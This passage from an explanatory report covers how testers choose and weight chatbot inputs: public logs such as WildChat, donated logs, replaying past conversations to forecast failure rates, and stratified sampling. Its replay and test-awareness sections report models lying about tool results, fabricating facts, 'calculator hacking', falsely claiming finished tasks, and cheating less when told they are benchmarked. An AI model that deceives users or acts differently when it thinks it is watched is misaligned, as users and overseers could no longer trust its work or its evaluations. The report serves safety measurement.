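Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat-4.8M with private data from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot for the general public. They sampled 11,905 people who used Copilot between April and September 2024, with about 250 for each number of active days, from one to 50 or more, so that they could describe occasional and frequent users separately. They used only WildChat conversations from before September 2024, because bulk traffic rose sharply after that.

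Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat and Copilot conversations by topic and by purpose, such as looking up a fact or generating text. WildChat's users made requests most like those of the heaviest Copilot users, who were active on at least 26 days, and less like those of occasional users, who were active on 1 to 10 days.

| Compared with WildChat | Divergence in purpose | Divergence in topic |
|---|---|---|
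| Occasional Copilot users | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Heavy Copilot users | 0.26 | 0.19 |

They do not give the base of the logarithm, so these figures are easier to compare with one another than with those in other studies. Even the smallest figure indicates a substantial difference.

The same pattern appeared among WildChat's occasional users. Programming made up 14.5% of their conversations, compared with 5.1% for occasional Copilot users, and creative writing made up 21.6%, compared with 3.5%. Travel, which matters to a rail company, made up only 0.6%, compared with 3.2%. WildChat was hosted on a website for AI developers, which probably explains some of these differences.

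At first sight, another study contradicts the finding. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, report that nearly 95% of the 2.64 million "users" in the full WildChat-4.8M have only one conversation. These don't sound like heavy users, but the two results are compatible for several reasons:

- **Addresses are not people.** WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled version of their internet address. Someone who moves from home to a café can appear as two users, and a program that sends requests through many addresses can appear as thousands. The number of addresses in WildChat rose steeply at the same time as the bulk traffic, which Karnam and colleagues included and Hicke and Tomlinson mostly left out.
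- **A few addresses supply much of the data.** If 95% of addresses have one conversation each, they account for just over half of the 4.74 million conversations. The other 5% supply the rest, at about 17 each.
- **One visit does not make someone a beginner.** A programmer who uses other chatbots every day may have tried WildChat only once. Hicke and Tomlinson found a resemblance in what people asked for, not in how often they returned.

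The very heaviest addresses do not explain the resemblance, because Hicke and Tomlinson had removed every address with more than 161 conversations.

One identifier can also represent many people. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare chatbots without an account. The site gave every visitor without a stored cookie the same identifier, which covered 50,628 conversations. The researchers also removed 14,893 conversations as automated traffic. These came from 119 identifiers, each used to start more than 20 conversations in a single day.

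Free access without an account may attract people who want to test a chatbot's limits, or who would rather not make certain requests under their own name. But WildChat's users knew that researchers would publish what they wrote, which may have discouraged some of them. The public version also excludes all conversations flagged as toxic.

These effects work in opposite directions. Hicke and Tomlinson classed 0.4% of occasional users' conversations in the public WildChat data as adult, compared with 0.6% in Copilot. A third of the original WildChat conversations were toxic, but after the flagged ones are removed, the data can appear to have slightly less adult content than a mainstream product. The comparison is rough, because each conversation received only one topic and some erotic stories probably counted as creative writing. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* reports that erotic and toxic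 content is still common in the released data.

The choice of log also affects the result. *WildVis* (2024), which introduces a tool for browsing chat logs, reports a cluster of requests for image-generator prompts in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M. An evaluation set could therefore look representative when compared with one log but not the other.

### Logs that users donate

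Under European data-protection law, people can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them. Karnam and colleagues used this right to collect chat logs from donors. They recruited 300 people in the United States and four European countries through Prolific, and paid each of them $5 to request their ChatGPT history and donate the conversations. The table compares the donated conversations with the full WildChat-4.8M and with 300 of its heavy users, whom the researchers chose at random from the 837 addresses that met the same activity requirements as the donors.

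| | WildChat, all | WildChat, heavy users | Donated log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 2,641,054 | 300 | 300 |
| Conversations | 4,743,336 | 125,495 | 138,231 |
| Exchanges per conversation | 1.7 | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Average active period, in days | 2 | 333 | 714 |

Donated conversations are much longer than WildChat's, even when both come from heavy users. Zeng and colleagues found that insults build up over a conversation. If so, a log of short conversations will contain few insults, and donated logs may give a better picture of users who lose patience. Karnam and colleagues studied topics, relationships with the chatbot, personal disclosures and who steered the conversation, but they did not test this possibility.

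Unlike recruited users and WildChat users, most donors wrote their messages long before anyone asked for them, so the study could not have changed how they wrote. Its requirements could still affect whose messages the log contains. Donors needed at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, which excludes occasional users and anyone who gave up early. They also had to let researchers read their history, which people who regularly abuse a chatbot may be less willing to do.

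Other testers cannot use this log because the researchers promised not to share it and to delete it within three years of the project's end. A company could ask people to donate their ChatGPT histories, but these would still differ from what people would type to a rail assistant.

### Which way each kind of input is biased

The public version of WildChat-4.8M contains less toxic material than WildChat's users produced, and therefore almost certainly fewer hostile messages. It is unclear whether it contains more or fewer hostile messages than a rail assistant would receive. LMSYS-Chat-1M probably has too many jailbreaks for this comparison, because its visitors came to test models and its researchers kept the unsafe conversations. It may still have too few insults of the kind frustrated customers send, since its visitors had no refund at stake and most of their conversations were short.

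Careless input is probably underrepresented in WildChat. Heavy Copilot users wrote more complex messages than occasional users and seemed to set clearer tasks, and WildChat's users resembled the heavy users in what they asked for. This evidence is indirect because Hicke and Tomlinson did not count spelling mistakes, missing details or contradictions. Templated bulk traffic lowers the share of careless input further. If careless input made up 5% of the public version and none of it came from templates, removing the templated traffic would raise its share to about 8%.

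Public chat logs may overstate or understate how much bizarre input an assistant will receive. A few programs and persistent users inflate the number of odd messages without adding much variety, but removing toxic conversations probably removes some of the strangest ones. People also send different kinds of odd messages to a general chatbot than to a company's assistant. For example, users are unlikely to ask a rail company's assistant for 30 versions of a time-travel story, but someone might ask it which carriage their soup should travel in.

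Testers can interpret a comparison better if they know which way the log is probably biased. WildChat probably has too few careless inputs, so an evaluation set with a smaller share of them almost certainly needs more, and a set with the same share may also need more. LMSYS-Chat-1M probably has a larger share of jailbreaks than a rail assistant would receive, so a smaller share in the evaluation set is much weaker evidence of a problem.

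## Replaying past conversations to forecast failure rates

A company whose assistant is already in use can test a new version on its own users' conversations instead of a public log. Before release, it can give the new version the messages people sent to the old one and count how often the replies fail. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists the method alongside fixed tests, monitoring and deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave.

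Selection bias was one reason for developing the method. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), testers usually build safety tests around particular failures and the situations that have produced them before. The results may therefore be a poor measure of how often those failures happen in ordinary use.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) describe the method in detail in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They compared the method's forecasts with the failure rates they measured after the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

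### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has six steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, giving every eligible message the same chance.
2. Cut each conversation off after the sampled message. Keep everything before it, including the current model's replies.
3. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to real use.
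4. Search the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody was tracking, and add them to the list.
5. Fix the grading instructions, then have a language model grade the replies for each failure on the list. The share that fail is the forecast.
6. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model, and compare the two rates.

Suppose a passenger sends a rail company's assistant six messages arguing about a refund, and the sample contains the fifth. The new version reads the passenger's first five messages and the old version's four replies, then writes its own answer to the fifth. The replay omits the sixth message because the passenger wrote it in response to the old version.

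Sampling individual messages makes a 20-message conversation ten times as likely as a two-message one to supply any given evaluation item. This gives long arguments their proper weight in a failure rate per reply.

Replay needs less prompt filtering than benchmarks such as WildBench and Arena-Hard, whose prompts had to separate strong models from weak ones. A grader checking for harassment or invented search results can assess a reply to "refund???" just as well as a reply to a well-written request.

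Comparing the forecast with the failure rate measured after release tests the forecast but not the grader. A grader that misses half of all insults will do so both before and after release, so the two rates may match even though each is half the true rate. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but acknowledge that these graders may be imperfect.

### Measuring how far off a forecast is

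Williams and colleagues measure accuracy with the symmetric multiplicative error, which is the larger of two rates divided by the smaller:

error = the larger of (forecast ÷ actual) and (actual ÷ forecast)

A perfect forecast has an error of 1. If 40 replies in 100,000 turn out to be abusive, forecasts of 20 and 80 both have an error of 2.

A rate of zero would make the error infinite, so the analysis adds half a failure to every count and one to the number of replies. A failure that never appears in 100,000 replies is given a rate of about 0.5 per 100,000.

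The measure treats a forecast of 1 against an actual rate of 2 the same as a forecast of 100 against 200, which is useful when the rare failures are the serious ones. For their formal tests, Williams and colleagues used a score based on how improbable the observed number of failures would be if the forecast were correct. That score penalizes an error of a given ratio more when the failure is common.

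### Which failures became more common

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the rest involved misleading the user.

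For nine of the disallowed-content categories, replay could be compared with OpenAI's existing stress test, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models fail. Nine categories and three releases give 27 changes in failure rate. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall.

| Size of the actual change | Changes | Replay right | Stress test right |
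|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | **12** | 7 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |

Replay did much better than the stress test on the large changes, but neither method did much better than chance on the small ones. Three of the stress test's six misses on large changes were for extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test could not predict a direction. Excluding extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the stress test in 7.

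Some of replay's successes are also based on very few failures. Its rate for extremism rose from 0.8 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 1.3 for GPT-5.4, a difference of one reply in a sample of 200,000.

Before a model's release, a tester does not know which changes will be large and can go only by the size of the forecast. Based on the rates that Williams and colleagues published, replay predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10 of those 12. Both mistakes concerned GPT-5.2. Replay predicted sharp falls in violence and in help with violent crime, but the rate of violence barely changed and the rate of help with violent crime rose.

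### How close the forecast rates were

OpenAI reports that the median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5, and that forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A correlation that high is easier to reach when some failures are hundreds of times as common as others, and forecasts can still be wrong by a factor of two.

GPT-5.4 provided the strictest test because Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and statistical tests before its release. They later made the replay more realistic and revised the forecasts, but before looking at the results.

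They compared the revised forecasts with two alternatives, one of which was the stress test. A stress test alone doesn't give an actual failure rate, so for each category they fitted a line relating the three earlier models' stress-test results to their actual failure rates, and used it to convert GPT-5.4's result into a rate. The conversion was still badly off where GPT-5.4 had failed none of the prompts. For extremism, it gave a rate of 0.1 per 100,000, when the actual rate was 4.6.

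Replay was closer than the converted stress test in six of nine categories, and its average score was better (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues corrected an error in the stress-test estimates after they had seen the outcomes, so they do not treat this result as confirmatory.

Replay did no better overall than the other alternative, which was to assume that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, and chance alone would produce a result at least as favourable to replay about two-thirds of the time (p = 0.66).

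Replay had a smaller error than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Dividing the categories this way favours replay, because the previous rate is always a poor forecast where the rate changed a lot. But developers most need to know about large changes, which the previous rate can never predict.

The table shows seven of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

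| Failure | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
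| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

"Lying about tools" means misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result. Replay correctly forecast that the rate of such lies would roughly triple, which nobody could have predicted from GPT-5.2's rate alone. In the overall score, this correct forecast almost exactly offset the bad one for fabricated facts, where the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise.

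In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. The problem became three times as common, although a developer who trusted the forecast would have expected it to almost disappear.

Even the more typical errors matter when a developer compares two similar models. OpenAI's published harassment estimates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differ by a factor of only 1.2, while the harassment forecast in the table was off by a factor of 1.7.

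### Separating a bad replay from a change in the inputs

A forecast can fail because people send the new model different messages, or because the replay does not reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4. These inputs came from the right period, so any difference from GPT-5.4's actual failure rate had to come from the replay itself. To measure the effect of the inputs, they compared this run with the replay of GPT-5.2's conversations to GPT-5.4.

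The largest errors came mainly from the replay conditions. If those had been perfect, the worst error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between their software for generating replies and the software that serves ChatGPT's users, which they have since fixed. Web searches are harder to fix because the results change from day to day.

The mix of inputs evidently changed little enough between two ChatGPT releases for old conversations to remain useful. But both sets of conversations came from real users of the same product, only weeks or months apart. Recruited users write for different reasons than real users do, so this result does not show that the source of the inputs is unimportant in general.

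For the typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Williams and colleagues conclude that the newest conversations are probably the best to replay. However, OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation.

A rail company could use the first of these checks before it has a new version to test. It would replay last month's messages to the version that originally answered them and compare the resulting failure rate with the one in its log. If the two rates differ, the company needs to fix its replay before relying on any forecast.

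### Replaying the work of agents

Replay is harder when the system takes actions as well as talking. A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and its next step depends on what the files contained and which services were working. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5 took over from GPT-5.4 for the final part of each task, and GPT-5.4 played the tools. The imitation drew on four sources:

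- the record of what happened in the original task
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time
- a database of earlier tool requests and their results
- access to network services that allowed reading but not writing

To check realism, they showed a language model the real and the replayed ending of a task and asked which was real. It mistook the replayed ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the imitation had none of these sources and 49.5% when it had all four. Guessing would give 50%. When they replayed GPT-5.4's tasks to GPT-5.4, the failure rates were also similar to the real ones.

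OpenAI has continued to use the method. When it replayed more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, it found about half as many serious signs of misbehaviour from GPT-6 Astra as from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

These tasks were real work rather than invented assignments. But the users were all OpenAI employees, so a low failure rate in this replay may not carry over to the public.

### WildChat in place of private logs

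Outside researchers cannot see OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat could replace them. They randomly sampled 100,000 WildChat conversations, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in each, and compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT.

Forecasts based on WildChat had an average error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would fail less often, where guessing would give 50%.

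This result is surprisingly good for an old, self-selected sample. The conversations dated from 2023 and 2024, but they came from real people with their own purposes. For ordinary chat, they gave a usable first estimate of which failures were common and which were rare.

Whether an error of 2.44 is acceptable depends on the decision. The recruited set in the rail example had an error of 2.25, which would be about average for a WildChat forecast. With an error of that size, a tester could still distinguish a failure that affects one reply in 500 from one that affects one in 50,000, but could easily miss an improvement or a decline between two versions.

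The extra error also cannot all be attributed to who contributed to WildChat, because its conversations were older and usually shorter than ChatGPT's, and the study did not vary age, length and type of user separately. The study included no recruited users, so it does not estimate how well their messages would have forecast failure rates.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models by adding GPT-5 and an older model, o3, so their averages are not comparable with those from the three-model study. They found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. Replaying WildChat conversations also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to that in real use, although the models in the original conversations had never done it.

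The forecasts were much worse for six kinds of failure that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as misstating a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. They report errors about 37 times as large as for the other categories. That ratio is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, since six of the eight are agent-like. The two figures probably come from different kinds of average. Errors were also significantly larger for agent-like failures in a separate statistical test, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

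The poor result is unsurprising given what WildChat contains. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Few people in 2023 asked a chatbot to carry out long tasks with tools.

Developers seldom publish a model's full reasoning, which puts outside researchers at another disadvantage. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the increase may have been due to chance. In the five-model study, the error rose from 3.6 to 4.0. Judgements about whether a model had concealed its uncertainty lost the most accuracy.

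Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies. They gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 look for anything misaligned in the replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.973.

It is unclear why results from everyday WildChat conversations match Petri's stress-test results so closely. Both may measure a general tendency to behave safely, or Petri's scores may depend largely on common faults such as invented facts, in which case the match would be weak evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour. An OpenAI model also judged the WildChat replies and may have favoured those from OpenAI models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but this does not rule out favouritism because o3 is also an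 OpenAI model.

### Conversations that the replay leaves out

Williams and colleagues drew their ChatGPT sample at random, but only from conversations they were able and permitted to use. They left out:

- people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models
- Temporary Chats, which users can choose for individual conversations
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
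- traffic through the API, which other companies use to build their own products
- Codex, apart from the separate study of employees' tasks
- conversations with file attachments
- OpenAI employees' own chats

Some of these exclusions could remove difficult inputs. People may prefer a Temporary Chat for a request that embarrasses them or that they think breaks the rules. A passenger who cannot explain a problem may attach a screenshot instead. A rail assistant that ran on OpenAI's models through the API would not appear in the sample.

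The accuracy of the forecasts is no evidence that they hold for these groups, because the researchers also excluded these groups when they measured the actual rates. Suppose the excluded exchanges are a fifth of the total and fail three times as often as the rest. If the forecast and the measured rate are both 50 per 100,000, the forecast looks perfect, but the rate across all exchanges is 70 per 100,000.

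Williams and colleagues therefore say that their estimates best represent the filtered traffic. A company could measure part of the difference without reading private messages, for example by comparing how often users with and without each setting press the thumbs-down button, if its privacy rules allow this. However, hostile users may use the button differently from others.

### Reactions and rare failures

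The replay stops after one reply, so it cannot show how people would respond to the new model, and the only anger it contains is what the old version provoked.

In early experiments, Williams and colleagues tried replaying several turns, but this did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. That is some evidence that the effect was small between successive GPT-5 models. They warn against assuming the same when a model gains a major new ability, since people would then bring it tasks that no old conversation contains.

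Replaying too few conversations can miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards.

They also calculated how common a new kind of failure would have to be for them to find it reliably in their audit. They assumed that they would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were no more than ten new kinds. They allowed a 5% chance of missing at least one, or 0.5% for each. A failure expected to appear 20 times has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. In 700,000 items, 20 appearances is a rate of 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000.

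The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of failure. If the assumptions hold, any that existed were rarer than this threshold. But in a service that sends a million replies a day, a failure just below the threshold could still happen 28 times daily. The threshold also depends on the size of the log. A rail company with 20,000 messages could make the same claim only for failures that affect at least 0.1% of replies.

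The assumption that the audit detects anything that appears in it ten times has had little testing. The evidence for it is that the audit would have found calculator hacking, which was common in GPT-5.1, before that model's release.

The threshold is lower for a known failure because testers can look for it directly. OpenAI puts the limit of its replay at about one failure in 200,000 messages. With 200,000 replies, a tester would expect to see only one such failure, so the measured rate would be very uncertain.

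### How often models recognise a test

The calculations so far assume that a system responds to the same input the same way in a test as in real use. That may be false if the model can distinguish tests from real use, and then even a dataset with exactly the right mix of users could give the wrong failure rate.

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly identified as tests 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of conventional tests, which included mathematics exams, coding tasks and scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving. It mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests, often because the user was trying out the model or asking for help with school work. According to OpenAI, it classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, so it was apparently no more likely to take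 a replayed conversation for a test than a real one.

The conventional tests had obvious signs of being tests, such as exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". The researchers had asked GPT-5.2 to look for such signs, but a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it while working, so they also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote during each task. GPT-5.2 considered how someone might grade or monitor it in 0.12% of real conversations and in 0.84% to 76% of test records, depending on the group of tests.

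Recognizing a test does not always make a model behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent encountered a warning or a restriction during a long task. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

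Newer models may react more strongly to being told that they are being evaluated. In a small and tentative experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of attempts, down from 34%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

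None of these studies measured how often a model recognises chat messages from recruited users. Complete, polite requests that all closely follow the same instructions might allow a model to detect the test, or they might pass for ordinary conversation. A rail company could find out by mixing recruited users' conversations with those of real customers and asking the model behind its assistant to tell them apart.

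## Sampling rare inputs from logs with known probabilities

A simple random sample of a deployment log represents its users fairly, but most of it is routine. If three in every 1,000 conversations go wrong, reading 2,000 will turn up about six failures, too few to show what is causing them. Reading only suspicious conversations turns up many more failures but gives no failure rate. Survey statisticians sample suspicious items at a higher, known rate and correct for it in the calculation. Williams and colleagues suggest the same method for failures too rare to show up when they replay past conversations.

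### The procedure

Testers divide the log into strata, which are groups that they sample separately. The simplest version has two:

1. List every conversation that the failure rate should describe.
2. Run a cheap classifier, such as a list of phrases or a small language model, over the whole list to flag conversations that look risky.
3. Draw one random sample from the flagged stratum and another from the unflagged stratum. Record each conversation's inclusion probability, which is the number drawn from its stratum divided by the size of the stratum.
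4. Mix the two samples and have reviewers label them carefully, without telling them which conversations the classifier flagged.
5. Weight each conversation by the inverse of its inclusion probability. Add up the weights of the failures and divide by the number of conversations in the log.

A conversation with a 1-in-20 chance of selection gets a weight of 20, because it stands for itself and 19 others that nobody read.

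A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the failures it misses stay in the unflagged stratum, where they still have a known chance of selection. This matters in practice, since OpenAI's 2023 moderation tool missed nearly nine in ten of the toxic messages in ToxicChat.

### A worked example

Suppose a rail company wants to know how often its assistant promises a refund the passenger is not entitled to. It has a log of 1,000,000 conversations, and its classifier flags 2% of them. Reviewers read 1,000 flagged conversations and 1,000 unflagged ones. They find 100 failures among the flagged conversations and one among the unflagged.

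| Stratum | Conversations | Reviewed | Inclusion probability | Weight | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Unflagged | 980,000 | 1,000 | about 0.1% | 980 | 1 | 980 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | | | 101 | **2,980** |

The estimated failure rate is 2,980 in 1,000,000, or 0.298%. Without the weights, the company would have calculated a rate of about 5% (101 failures in 2,000 conversations), which is about 17 times the weighted estimate.

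A third of the estimate rests on the single unflagged failure. If the reviewers had happened to find none, the estimate would have been 0.2%, and if they had found two, it would have been 0.396%. The standard error shows the same weakness. For a stratum with failure rate *p* and *n* reviews,

variance from the stratum = (its share of the log)² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*

The standard error is the square root of the sum of the strata's contributions to the variance, here about 0.100 percentage points. The unflagged stratum contributes 96% of the variance. A simple random sample of 2,000 conversations would have a standard error of 0.122 points, so the stratified sample is somewhat more precise. It also supplies 101 failures to study, compared with about six from the simple random sample.

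The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 0.10% to 0.49%. The lower end is implausibly low, because the flagged conversations alone account for a rate of about 0.2%. The usual formula works badly when a stratum contains only one failure. For one failure in a sample of 1,000, an exact interval is about 0.003% to 0.56%. If the flagged stratum contains 2,000 failures, the overall rate could be from about 0.2% to 0.7%.

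The company can use the same weights to make other estimates from the log, such as how often the assistant fails with hostile passengers. For this estimate, it divides the total weight of the failed hostile conversations by the total weight of all hostile conversations in the sample. Statisticians call this kind of ratio a Hájek estimator. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a comparison of ways to choose test inputs for models that work with code, uses one because it is more stable when inclusion probabilities differ widely.

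Only the relative sizes of the weights matter in such a ratio. For example, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that add abilities to AI agents. One website supplied 64.4% of the skills and another 35.6%, but the researchers took half of their sample from each, so they gave skills from the first site a weight of 0.644 ÷ 0.5 = 1.29 and those from the second a weight of 0.71.

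Some conversations can enter a sample by more than one route. If one classifier's flag gives a conversation a 5% chance of selection and another's gives it an independent 2% chance, its inclusion probability is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98, or 6.9%. A conversation that an engineer forwards because it looks alarming has no inclusion probability, so it can't count toward the estimated rate.

### How to divide the reviews

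The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out how to divide a fixed number of reviews so that the standard error is as small as possible. The number of reviews in each stratum should be proportional to

size of the stratum × √(*p* × (1 − *p*))

The square root measures how much the results vary within the stratum. In the example, the product is 6,000 for the flagged stratum and about 31,000 for the unflagged one, so the company should put only about 325 of its 2,000 reviews in the flagged stratum. The table compares this plan with others, assuming the failure rates found above are the true rates.

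| Plan | Flagged reviews | Unflagged reviews | Failures expected | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 40 | about 1,960 | 6 | 0.122 |
| Neyman allocation | 325 | 1,675 | 34 | **0.083** |
| Equal split | 1,000 | 1,000 | 101 | 0.100 |
| Mostly flagged | 1,900 | 100 | 190 | 0.310 |
| Flagged only | 2,000 | 0 | **200** | no estimate |

Reading only flagged conversations finds the most failures, 200 in this case, but it is the worst way to measure how common failures are because the company learns nothing about the other 98% of its log. It could conclude only that the overall rate is at least about 0.2%. To estimate that rate, the company has to review some conversations from the unflagged stratum, even if it can do only a few reviews in total.

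An equal split gives the most precise estimate only when Neyman's product is the same for both strata, and a split in proportion to size does so only when results vary by the same amount within each stratum. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) derives both conditions for a related forecasting problem. In the refund example, an equal split would be best only if the flagged stratum were about five times as large as it is.

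The quality of the classifier also matters. If failures were equally common among flagged and unflagged inputs, an equal split would give a standard error of 0.169 points, worse than a simple random sample, because half of the reviews would go to 2% of the log.

Neyman's formula requires failure rates that nobody knows in advance. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) estimates them from a pilot in which reviewers label ten items from every stratum, then uses the estimates to divide the remaining reviews. It adds half a success and half a failure to each stratum's pilot counts. Otherwise, a stratum with no failures in the pilot would seem to have no variation, and the formula would give it no further reviews.

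A pilot of ten items per stratum is too small when failures are very rare. In the refund example, it would typically find one flagged failure and no unflagged ones. The formula would then allocate only about 64 of the remaining 1,980 reviews to the flagged stratum, and the standard error would be 0.099 points, hardly better than an equal split. A pilot of 200 items per stratum would typically lead to about 375 flagged reviews in total and a standard error of 0.083 points, which is very close to the lowest possible.

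A classifier that gives a score rather than a yes or no allows more than two strata. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a model that finds paragraphs about topics such as wages in notes from a central bank's meetings with companies. Few of the paragraphs concern wages. In a simulation, the researchers drew 60 paragraphs from each of ten bands of model scores and weighted the results. The variance of their estimate of recall, the share of relevant paragraphs that the model finds, was almost three times smaller than with simple random sampling.

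### When reviewers find no failures

Kaur's calculation that 299 clean results limit the failure rate to about 1% has a general form. If a system fails at rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent conversations contain no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

upper 95% limit = 3 ÷ *n*

This is the rule of three.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, give an example in which an upper limit on the failure rate is not enough. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to compare secret passwords without leaking information. In 2,000 attempts, both the original model and the trained one typically had no failures. Both failure rates were therefore probably below 0.15%, but the test could not show whether the training had helped.

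In a stratified sample, testers have to apply the rule to each stratum separately. If the rail company's reviewers had found no failures in 1,000 unflagged conversations, the upper limit on that stratum's failure rate would be 0.3%, or 2,940 failures, which is more than the estimated 2,000 in the flagged stratum. To lower that limit to 200 failures, the reviewers would have to read about 14,700 unflagged conversations without finding a failure.

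### Mistakes by the reviewer or grader

A single wrong label in the unflagged stratum changes the estimate by 980 failures. If reviewers wrongly failed one good conversation in 1,000, they would record about one failure on average among the unflagged conversations even if none existed. The company should therefore have a second person check every failure recorded in that stratum.

The problem is worse with an automatic grader. Suppose a language model catches 90% of failures and wrongly fails 1% of good conversations. Its grades would give a failure rate of about 1.09% in the unflagged stratum, where the true rate is 0.1%. The estimate for the whole log would be 1.27%, more than four times the true rate of 0.298%.

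If the company knows both of the grader's error rates, it can correct each stratum's result:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of failures caught − false-alarm rate)

But it would have to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. If it measured that rate on 1,000 good conversations, the standard error would be about 0.3 percentage points, three times the failure rate it is trying to estimate. It would be easier to have people check the failures the grader reports, about 11 per 1,000 unflagged conversations. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the failures the grader missed, so people also need to check a random sample of the conversations it passed.

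Two graders can agree on most cases and still differ widely on rare ones. In *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), two automatic graders judged whether chatbots had refused users' requests. They agreed on 89% of the first responses that both labeled. But in one group of conversations with GPT-4o mini, using the second grader alone lowered the refusal count from 978 to 339.

Uncertain labels can also noticeably change an estimate, which a single percentage hides. *Agent Skills in the Wild* reports security flaws in 26.1% of skills, leaving out cases where its classifier was unsure. Counting all of those as flawed would raise the figure to 29.9%. The researchers checked 50 of the uncertain cases by hand, judged 44% to be real flaws, and could not agree on another 18%.

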